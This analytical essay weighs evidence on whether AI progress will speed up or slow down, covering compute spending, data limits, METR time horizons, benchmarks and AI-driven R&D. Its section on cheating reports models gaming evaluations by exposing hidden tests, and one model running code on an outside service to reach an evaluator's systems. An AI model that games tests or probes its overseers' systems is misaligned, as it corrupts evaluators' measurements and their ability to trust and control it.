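Epoch AI's interval for performance per dollar gives a range of 18 to 30 years, so the slowdown would be severe even at the optimistic end if spending stayed flat. If spending grew slowly instead, the answer would lie between the second and third rows.

Nesov's critics pointed out that Nvidia charges far more for a chip than it costs to make, and that weaker demand might force its prices down. Nesov replied that removing the avoidable margins would save fewer than three of the 22 years, because that price drop can happen only once. Another commenter expected chip factories to keep expanding, which together with better hardware would give about 1.56-fold growth a year.

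His near-term forecast has held up well. The Abilene system he described is equivalent to a little over a million H100s, and Epoch AI projected about a million there for November 2026. Funding has been easier to raise than he feared. The $140 billion system of 2028 would cost about a fifth of the combined capex that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect this year. His $770 billion system would cost more than all of it, so funding still seems likely to limit growth, but this may happen a little later than he forecast, depending on what AI earns.

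Data centre construction may fall behind Nesov's trend before funding does. His 2028 system would match about 15 million H100s, while the largest data centre that Epoch AI foresees by January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would match 3.7 million. Laboratories could train a model across several sites at once, as Google did for Gemini Ultra, but they would need to do so on a much larger scale.

### Would algorithms make up for slower compute?

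If spending stopped growing, effective compute could still grow quickly, provided algorithmic progress continued. Effective compute now grows 13.5-fold a year. With flat spending and algorithmic efficiency still improving 2.7-fold a year, it would grow fourfold a year, and a 10,000-fold increase would take 6.6 years instead of 3.5.

Whitfill and colleagues think algorithms would slow down too. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. Ideas become harder to find as progress continues, so a steady rate of discovery needs ever more experiments. If the horizon follows a power law in effective compute, its growth rate comes out proportional to the growth rate of compute:

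growth of horizon = c × growth of compute

where c is a constant and both growth rates are logarithmic. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. If compute growth fell from fivefold to 1.49-fold a year, a horizon that had doubled every seven months would double only about every 28.

They tested part of the model on two published model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. After accounting for differences between families and benchmarks, a power law with one shared slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation in horizon. The fit levelled off somewhat among the largest models, but adjusting for how efficiently each had used its compute removed some of this effect. They acknowledge that two families are limited evidence.

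They then used OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI that completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability is projected to arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

Both dates already look too late. The best models can now finish tasks that take a person a week, and a month is about two doublings longer. At the old rate of seven months per doubling, models would be able to finish month-long tasks by early 2028. The estimated delay might still be right for harder milestones that AI hasn't reached when compute growth slows.

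The model assumes that compute, rather than researchers' time, limits the discovery of algorithms. If automated researchers could make much better use of the same chips, progress could continue after compute slowed. Whether they could is probably the main disagreement about what a funding limit would do. The evidence that algorithmic gains depend on scale supports Whitfill and colleagues, but it comes from a period when people did nearly all the research.

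One commenter on Nesov's essay guessed that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress would not look obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because laboratories take a while to learn how to use the chips they already have.

### Running out of text

Nesov also expects the shortage of text to be more limiting than earlier estimates implied. Many current models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their adjustable numbers for each token. This saves compute, but making the best use of compute then takes more text. A model that uses one in 32 of its numbers for each token needs about six times as many training tokens per number used as an ordinary model does.

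By his estimate, such a model would ideally be trained on 400 trillion tokens at the compute level of 2026. Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion before filtering, and the datasets that Meta and Alibaba described in 2025 had 36 to 40 trillion. Repeating a text up to about five times works almost as well as using fresh text, and up to 15 repetitions still help somewhat, so repetition could nearly meet the 2026 requirement. At the compute level of 2028, the model would ideally be trained on 1,400 trillion tokens, or 100 trillion repeated 14 times.

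A commenter suspected that the shortage of text was even worse, because large datasets already contain a lot of similar material. Ten thousand descriptions of different churches may teach a model little more about churches than the first thousand. But Nesov's figures are for the most efficient use of compute, and a laboratory can accept a less efficient model. It can also train on generated data, so the shortage seems more likely to make progress increasingly expensive than to set a fixed limit, at least in mathematics and programming.

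### Larger projects take longer

An essay from Epoch AI gives a different reason for a slowdown. It argues that larger investments lengthen the time between planning a new model and releasing it, because each increase in scale requires a slower kind of construction. This argument does not fit easily with the institute's own *AI in 2030*.

| A laboratory's investment in compute | What it has to do | Lead time |
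|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Investors are unlikely to commit a trillion dollars at once. They would rather pay for a tenfold increase, see what it earns, and then decide whether to fund the next. When each step takes longer, they wait longer for the evidence that would justify another.

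Epoch AI estimates in an essay that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had roughly $15 billion worth of compute when the essay appeared, and this was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have reached a trillion dollars around 2030, but longer lead times delay this to about 2035. The date is quite uncertain, because a caveat near the end of the essay gives eight months per tenfold increase as the usual figure and four months as plausible.

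The argument applies to all the compute a laboratory owns, but Epoch AI acknowledged that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if laboratories gave them a larger share of their chips. Builders have also finished data centres faster than usual. xAI built its first Colossus data centre, where it trained Grok 3, in 122 days, though gigawatt-scale sites now take about two years.

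The size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. But Epoch expects no site meaningfully larger than the current leader, Colossus 2, until the second half of 2027. Two much larger sites should then bring the record size back to its trend by early 2028. We would expect a year's gap followed by a large jump if projects were getting larger and taking longer to build. If either site is late, the slowdown will be easier to see.

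### Can models keep thinking for longer?

Reasoning models improved quickly after late 2024, and how much of that improvement can be repeated depends on what caused it. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* separates two effects of reinforcement learning, which may improve a model's answers at a given length and also teaches the model to make good use of longer ones.

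On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, the first effect added 6 percentage points. Letting the model reason up to 30 times as long added another 28 points, or 82% of the total gain. On GPQA, the first effect added 9 points, but longer reasoning still accounted for most of the gain.

A laboratory pays to train a model once, but longer thinking adds to the cost of every answer. If answering a question cost 10 cents, thinking 30 times as long would raise the cost to $3. Another 30-fold increase would raise it to $90, and a third to $2,700. A company might pay $2,700 for a new drug candidate, but few people would pay that much for help with a spreadsheet.

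More reinforcement learning could replace some of the thinking, but the increase would have to be very large. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated from the results of OpenAI's reasoning models that matching the gain from 100 times as much thinking takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Laboratories could manage the early increases because they began with very little. Ord expects further increases to become impractical soon.

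Nesov's related worry was that reinforcement learning might only bring out abilities the base model already had. In one experiment he cites, the trained models solved more problems than the base models when given a few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. Training had made right answers more likely without making more problems solvable. Since then, AI has saturated the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which makes such a tight limit look doubtful, although the base models have also improved.

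Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* accepts that longer thinking is often the cheaper way to solve problems a model can already manage. But it argues that the cost will not last, because the price of any given level of performance falls so quickly. Epoch AI estimates that this price falls by a factor of between nine and 900 a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest rate, a 30-fold rise in cost would disappear in about a year and a half. The paper also points out that Ord had little data on reinforcement learning, and that laboratories have probably become much more efficient at it since those first models.

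Running agents has become more efficient too, but by less. Epoch AI estimates that in a year the world's capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute did about 1.8 times as much of this work. This figure measures the speed of the hardware and software. It leaves out the savings from getting a smaller model to do a larger one's job, which may explain why it is so far below ninefold.

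Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, weakens Ord's conclusion further in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. A model that uses ten times as much compute on a task ten times as long hasn't become less economical, since a person would also charge more for the longer task. Redwood therefore checks whether the AI's cost has risen as a fraction of what a human would cost. If a new model does better at the same low fraction of human cost, the gain did not come from spending more on inference.

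Ord seems right that the first jump in models' thinking time was unusually cheap and that laboratories can't repeat it every year at the same price. But his evidence doesn't show that progress must slow afterward, because falling prices make more thinking affordable and later models may improve in other ways.

### Power, memory and permission to build

Electricity could limit AI's growth even if money did not. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest sites now use about a gigawatt each. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI estimated that the power needed for the largest training runs was growing 2.1-fold a year and could reach 10 gigawatts by 2030, an amount only the largest power plants produce.

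Perhaps nobody will manage to supply one run on that scale by then. Companies can spread a run over several sites, build solar panels with batteries, or generate power from gas without waiting for a grid connection. These methods cost more, but electricity is a small part of an AI data centre's cost compared with the chips, so laboratories can afford the higher price and the delay probably matters more to them.

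Chips present a similar problem. AI processors need fast memory mounted beside them, so a memory shortage can hold up even finished processors. A commenter on Nesov's essay estimated in 2025 that AI used only 5% to 10% of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading chips. AI could take capacity from phones and other products about as fast as suppliers could provide the memory and packaging. Once AI has taken that capacity, growth depends on new factories, which take four to five years to build.

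The supply of AI chips was still growing quickly in late 2026. Epoch AI reports that shipments of the AI chips Broadcom makes with Google doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a move to faster ones.

Permission to build is the limit that money affects least. In the United States, state and local governments can refuse a data centre, restrict its use of water and power, or make the developer pay for new power lines. A single refusal usually delays the developer, who can look for another site. Restrictions in many states at once would be far more serious because sites with available land and power would become scarce. Federal reviews can also be slow. Epoch AI notes that major environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average between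 2010 and 2018, though it expected them to be less of an obstacle under the present government.

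## Is measured progress speeding up or flattening?

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in a report by Kinniment and colleagues. According to its title, the capabilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The difficulty of measuring them makes it hard to say how fast they are improving.

### METR's new tasks

METR's old tasks had become too easy to tell the best models apart. The new set has much longer tasks, and METR still judges their difficulty by how long they take humans.

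Timing people on long tasks is expensive. One attempt at a week-long task takes 40 hours and costs $6,000 at $150 an hour, a rate METR has assumed for skilled work. Three attempts at each of 30 such tasks would cost $540,000. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the set it was then using, and had estimated how long the other 26 take.

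Errors in these estimates don't necessarily distort the trend. If METR overestimated the length of every task by 50%, every horizon would be 50% too long, but the doubling time would be the same. The trend would be wrong if the percentage error grew or shrank with task length, which is quite possible because most of the guesses are for the longest tasks.

METR found that growth is still exponential on tasks that a computer can check. It put the horizon of the newer models it tested, including Claude Opus 5.5, at "about a week". A working week of about 40 hours is 11 times the horizon of 3 hours and 34 minutes that METR gave GPT-5 in January. Claude Opus 5.5 came out 13 months after GPT-5, so the horizon has doubled about every four months. The comparison is rough, since the tasks have changed and "about a week" is imprecise, but it shows no sign of flattening.

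The models did much worse on tasks that call for judgment. They produced no useful evaluation designs and graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

Even so, the models have improved at designing evaluations. METR rates the newest ones "borderline above the bar", according to Newsroom America, up from "clearly below the bar" for the best models a year ago. If a design can be above the bar and still not be useful, the bar is probably low.

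Two verbal ratings are not enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the report, expects that trends on work that is hard to check will remain difficult to establish. The fast trajectory also requires judgment to improve, and METR's results are consistent both with judgment being a year or two behind and with it never catching up. The results fit Ruthenis's prediction and are modest evidence for his view.

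### Time horizons before the update

METR's earlier measurements are easier to compare with one another. In this table, the last row comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the others from METR's January figures.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
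| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

In March 2026, METR corrected some of the recent values downward by up to 20%, which is small compared with the width of the intervals.

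The doubling time depends on the year the fit begins. If the horizon doubles every d days, it grows by a factor of 2^(365/d) in a year.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6× |
| From 2023 | 131 days (interval 107 to 161) | 6.9× |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 17× |

The three doubling times get shorter, so growth in the horizon seems to have sped up. At a steady exponential rate, they would be about the same. The size of the speed-up is much less certain, because part of the change comes from METR's choice of tasks.

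In January METR enlarged its task set from 170 tasks to 228 and measured the same models again. GPT-4's time horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. That shortened the estimated doubling time between the two models from 6.2 months to 4.9.

The recent figures are noisy. The interval for Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours, covers 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at four months per doubling. Lee explains that to find an upper limit, METR needs tasks that a model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Its score contributed heavily to the impression that progress was accelerating, which he thinks could have been a statistical artifact. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that Claude Mythos Preview then reached roughly 16 hours, and that METR again warned that measurements at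 that level are noisy.

The horizon also depends heavily on how reliable the model has to be. On METR's older tasks, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR's formula shows where the difference comes from. Success is 80% when a − b·log t equals ln 4, so with natural logarithms

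50% horizon / 80% horizon = 4^(1/b)

where b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the 50% horizon is four times the 80% horizon. For Opus 4.5 it was nearly 11 times, which means that b was about 0.6 and the model sometimes failed short tasks and sometimes finished long ones.

### Do the tasks resemble real work?

METR lists several ways its tasks differ from ordinary work. A computer scores every task, no other agents take part, resources are seldom scarce, and a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. He concludes that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace a large share of office workers.

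I think that goes too far. Every model attempts the same tasks, so the chart is decent evidence that newer models are much better than older ones at this kind of work. Witkin's objections are much stronger against the conclusion that an AI with a 12-hour horizon can do a day and a half of somebody's job. Lee points out that in most workplaces, tasks depend on other tasks and on other people, goals change halfway through, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

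METR's measured time horizons can also be too low. A METR staff member argues in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by February 2026 agents had already built a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person many weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the horizons would suggest. These jobs had extremely clear specifications, and programmers have spent decades writing tests that check whether C compilers compile programs correctly.

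The same model can have a time horizon of months on a perfectly specified program and minutes on a vague request from a colleague. A single horizon per model averages over these differences, so it depends on which tasks METR includes.

### How cheating changes the score

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and got three different time horizons, depending on how it treated cheating. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* reports 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR discards the runs with cheating, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. The cheating included submitting code that revealed the contents of a task's hidden tests.

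The numbers can spread so far because they depend on how cheating is scored. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails the other two. Its success rate is 30% (3 of 10) if cheating counts as failure, 60% (3 of 5) if the cheating runs are excluded, and 80% (8 of 10) if cheating counts as success. Tasks of this length are therefore beyond the model's 50% horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

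METR said it did not regard any of the three rules as a robust measurement. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the run as a failure can underestimate the model. Discarding the run probably overestimates it, because models may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest. Counting the run as a success measures a different skill, that of finding holes in tests.

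The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, the difference due to the choice of rule equals a year and a half of progress, more than the time between GPT-5 and the models of late 2026.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported in July that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat. One had run code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. If stronger models cheat more skilfully and evaluators miss some of it, measured horizons will grow faster than real ability.

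### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index does not depend on any one set of tasks. Its statistical model treats a score on a benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the capability of the AI model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is how sharply scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI estimates all of these together from a large table of scores and then rescales C. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may share no test that is informative about both, but models released in between link them.

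The highest score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a gain of 17 points in 13 months. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, 17 points would be 3.4 doublings, or one every 3.8 months.

This agrees well with METR's data, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The rule of thumb comes from the models METR had tested, and both measures rely on tasks with definite right answers. Both could rise like this even if AI were hardly improving at other tasks.

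Epoch AI found acceleration on three metrics but not on WeirdML V2, which asks models to write machine-learning code for unusual problems without outside tools. Laboratories had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at that setup, which may explain the difference. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would have been hard to detect.

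Models that laboratories haven't released may be improving faster than public ones. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that, judging by public models alone, progress could have been steady apart from a single jump at Mythos. He thinks unreleased models rule this out, because METR found in its investigation at Anthropic that the company's internal index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

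Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that this index also covers easily checked tasks. A laboratory that was behind can also improve faster than the frontier for a while by catching up, which Naam thinks explains much of Anthropic's public record. The frontier as a whole gained 17 points in 13 months, which is a high rate and does not resemble a plateau. If that rate continued, it would be enough for the fast trajectory without further acceleration, provided the index measures the skills AGI needs.

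### What a saturated benchmark can't show

A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it, as they now do with the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A model far better at mathematics than GPT-6 Astra could score only slightly higher on that tier, so it can no longer show which of two leading models is better or how quickly they are improving.

Under the index's formula, a small gain in C raises the score by α·p(1 − p) times that gain, where p is the current score. Since p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.0196 at 98%, the same gain in capability raises the score only about one-thirteenth as much at 98%. The answer key may also be wrong for some of the remaining questions, so a higher score might not be a good sign.

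A benchmark can therefore make progress look faster or slower than it is. Suppose capability rises in equal steps, with α(C − D) going from −4 to −2, 0, 2 and 4. The score goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Someone who watched only the scores would see almost no progress, then a sudden leap, then a plateau. The test produces this S-curve even though capability rises steadily.

Sometimes the test itself is faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which had been the standard programming benchmark. According to Notes from the Circus, OpenAI's audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems it examined. Every leading model tested could also reproduce the original human solution or details of the problem statement for some tasks, evidently because it had seen them in training.

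OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, and the best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation because about 30% of those tasks were broken too. If all the broken tasks rejected correct solutions, a model with no prior information about the tests could not have scored much above 70%. So some of them must accept wrong solutions, or the models had such information. Either way, the rise in scores is poor evidence of how much the models improved at programming.

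When a benchmark saturates, researchers write a harder one, designed so that the best models score badly at first. A low score on a new test is therefore weak evidence of a slowdown.

### GDPx and the NanoGPT speedrun

On 2 November 2026, the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a test of professional work in eleven fields, including chip design, trading, biology, law and finance. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a finance task in which a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the facts in some 2,000 files. A model normally has up to eight hours for a task. SemiAnalysis averages the results of three attempts and gives every field the same weight.

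Earlier tests of paid work were much tidier. In GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, the prompt contains all the details the model needs. Brand and Burnham reviewed GDPval and two similar tests for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026). They expected models with better scores to be more useful in practice, but thought the tasks were too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole job.

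Claude Opus 5.5 came first on GDPx with 12%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. No model completed any law tasks, and only Gemini 4 Carbon completed any finance tasks.

Safety filters block requests that look dangerous, which lowered some of these scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (tests of whether a model stays within its rules). GPT-6 Astra comes first when those fields are excluded.

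The filters can't explain why the scores are so low, though. Astra averaged 9.6% over eleven equally weighted fields. Even if it scored zero in all three filtered fields, its average over the other eight would be 9.6 × 11/8, or 13.2%. Since Astra leads on those eight, no model can have averaged more than 13.2% on them.

A score like this could still rise quickly, because small gains in accuracy compound over a long task. If every task had 20 steps, going from 90% to 95% accuracy per step would raise the score from 12% to 36%.

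The fourteen companies that wrote the tasks sell training data to AI laboratories, so they have a commercial reason to look for work that models still fail at. GDPx is good evidence that leading models can't yet do most of these assignments alone. But it has been run only once, so it can't show whether models are improving faster or more slowly than before.

METR has tried to measure progress on one real research project, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, the volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's estimate that each 1% gain in speed costs about $2,500 in human labour. METR stresses that this figure is very uncertain.

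METR had six models work on the project separately, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, made no real progress. The newer GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1%, and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. METR estimates that people would have gained about 4% for the same amount. The comparison may be unfair to the models, because they started from the 78th record, when the easy improvements were presumably gone.

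The models did far worse on a speedrun than their time horizons might suggest, even though a computer can check the result instantly. The difficult part is having a good idea that nobody has tried. The models went from no success to a little in about a year, which doesn't strongly support either acceleration or flattening.

### What OpenAI and Google see at work

Laboratories now publish data on how well agents do the tasks their own researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates that the success rate on tasks needing two to four hours of human work rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks needing four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it announced Gemini 4 Argon, but that chart covers only one period, so it shows no trend.

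From these data, Naam puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is his own, and he raised it to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Horizons predicted from the Epoch index are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He argues that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would imply.

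Part of the gap comes from whose working time is measured. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's researchers estimate how long they would need themselves, a task they call one hour could be a ten-hour task on METR's scale. The remaining gap would be a factor of three or four, or about two doublings, which take eight months at the recent rate. On this reading, AI performance on real work is less than a year behind its performance on benchmarks.

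His claim that the gap is growing is harder to answer. METR's formula gives a rough time horizon from OpenAI's four percentages if each task is assigned its group's midpoint length on a logarithmic scale, which is 2.8 hours for one group and 5.7 hours for the other.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
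| 50% horizon from the formula | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| 80% horizon from the formula | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The 80% result is less certain because it extrapolates to tasks much shorter than those in the data, but it agrees with what Naam found. So OpenAI's data can support either the fast trajectory or the slow one, depending on how reliable you need the agent to be.

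Reliability seems to have improved quickly on METR's tidy tasks but slowly on OpenAI's real ones. Naam reads METR's chart as showing an 80% horizon of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 a few months earlier. METR changed its tasks in between, but hardly enough to explain a ninefold rise.

This is probably because real assignments can fail for reasons unrelated to their length. If one request in five were impossible or too vague to carry out, no agent could complete more than 80% of them, and the 80% horizon would be zero however good the model was. The 50% horizon would fall much less. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, but nobody knows exactly how many requests cannot be completed, and the result is very sensitive to that number near the 80% level.

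OpenAI warned that part of the rise in these percentages may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. For example, if agents succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 30% of all others, increasing monitoring from a fifth to two-fifths of all tasks would raise overall success from about 40% to 50% without any improvement in the model.

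Changes in users' habits can also raise or lower the success rate. As people come to trust agents, they hand over messier work and explain it less carefully, which lowers the rate even if the model is better. They may also learn what agents are good at and write clearer instructions, which raises it. Benchmarks avoid this problem because the tasks stay the same from one model to the next, at least until METR has to replace them.

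I trust the benchmarks more on whether models are improving, and the company data more on how much work an agent can do alone. The benchmarks show little sign of a plateau. An agent that succeeds half the time on a two-hour task can still save a researcher a lot of time if checking the result takes ten minutes. It is much less useful to a company that wants to hand over the job and stop checking, and for that company the recent improvement has been small.

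## Is AI speeding up its own development?

The strongest argument for fast progress is the research feedback loop, in which AI speeds up its own improvement. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

### A model of the loop

Economists often describe research with an equation of this form:

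growth rate of A = k · R^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is software efficiency, meaning how much capability a laboratory gets from a given amount of compute. R is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times the effort to double the growth rate, perhaps because its researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same effort produces half the growth rate once efficiency has doubled.

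When people do the research, R grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. If AI does it instead and R grows in proportion to A, the growth rate becomes k · A^(λ−β), which rises with A only if λ is greater than β. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

| Doubling of A | λ − β = 0.5 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
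| Second | 8.5 | 12 | 17 |
| Third | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 12 | 34 |
| Fifth | 3 | 12 | 48 |
| Total for a 32-fold gain | 2.8 years | 5 years | 11.2 years |

In the first column, the doubling times shrink so quickly that even infinitely many of them add up to only 41 months. Infinite efficiency is impossible, so a real loop would eventually hit a limit that the equation leaves out. In the last column, AI does all the research and progress still slows down, because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI's ability to find them.

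AI can also speed up research once without causing an explosion. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 1, as they could be in the last column, and the laboratory doubles its human research effort every year. Efficiency grows at a steady rate when λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. Without help from AI, efficiency doubles every two years. If AI multiplies each person's effort in proportion to A, efficiency doubles every year, which is twice as fast but still a steady rate.

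So if AI doubles the speed of a laboratory's progress, λ could still be above or below β. Showing that the loop was accelerating by itself would require further increases in speed without matching increases in people or chips.

### How compute and slow experiments could cap it

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Suppose labour and experiment compute are equally important, so R is the square root of their product. If AI multiplies the labour but the number of chips stays fixed, R grows only with the square root of A, and progress accelerates only if λ is more than twice β. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, doubling times would shrink if compute kept up with labour but stay at 12 months if compute were fixed.

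Better algorithms partly relieve this shortage by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. But some methods that work in small models fail in large ones, and testing a method in a large model still requires a full-scale training run.

The maximum speedup is smaller if labour can't replace experiments at all. If a project takes six months of thinking and programming followed by six months of waiting for results, an AI that did the first part instantly would only double the project's speed.

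Programming can become much faster without speeding up AI development as a whole by nearly as much. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since more code isn't necessarily better code.

In a July note published by METR (2026), Thomas Kwa worked out what the eightfold rise could mean for researchers. If programming and other research tasks were poor substitutes, researchers would move most of the time they saved to whatever else was holding them up. They would then have to program at least 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code, and would work 2.75 times as fast overall. If the two kinds of work were almost interchangeable, researchers would nearly double their time spent programming, so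 they would need to write code only 4.2 times as fast.

These are Kwa's own assumptions, and others at METR disagree with them. A commenter on his note said that AI let their team test more product ideas, but that the team found good ones about as often as before.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff studied research and development (R&D) at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staffing data and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic refused a small number of METR's requests for data, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed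 up its own development?*.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. This estimate is a judgment based on all the evidence, and not everyone on the team agreed with it.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

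That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1, which would leave almost no speedup to explain, to 2.9, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. It falls to 1.4 if models from other laboratories are included.

The drop to 1.4 suggests that part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, as Naam argues. It could also mean that Anthropic uses AI better than they do. The choice of tests may also matter. Benjamin Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the top end of Epoch AI's index. Programming is probably more relevant to the feedback loop than mathematics, but it is also where laboratories have concentrated their training.

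METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. That difference makes sense because the models of late 2025 were much less useful to researchers than those of a year later.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public must rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal.

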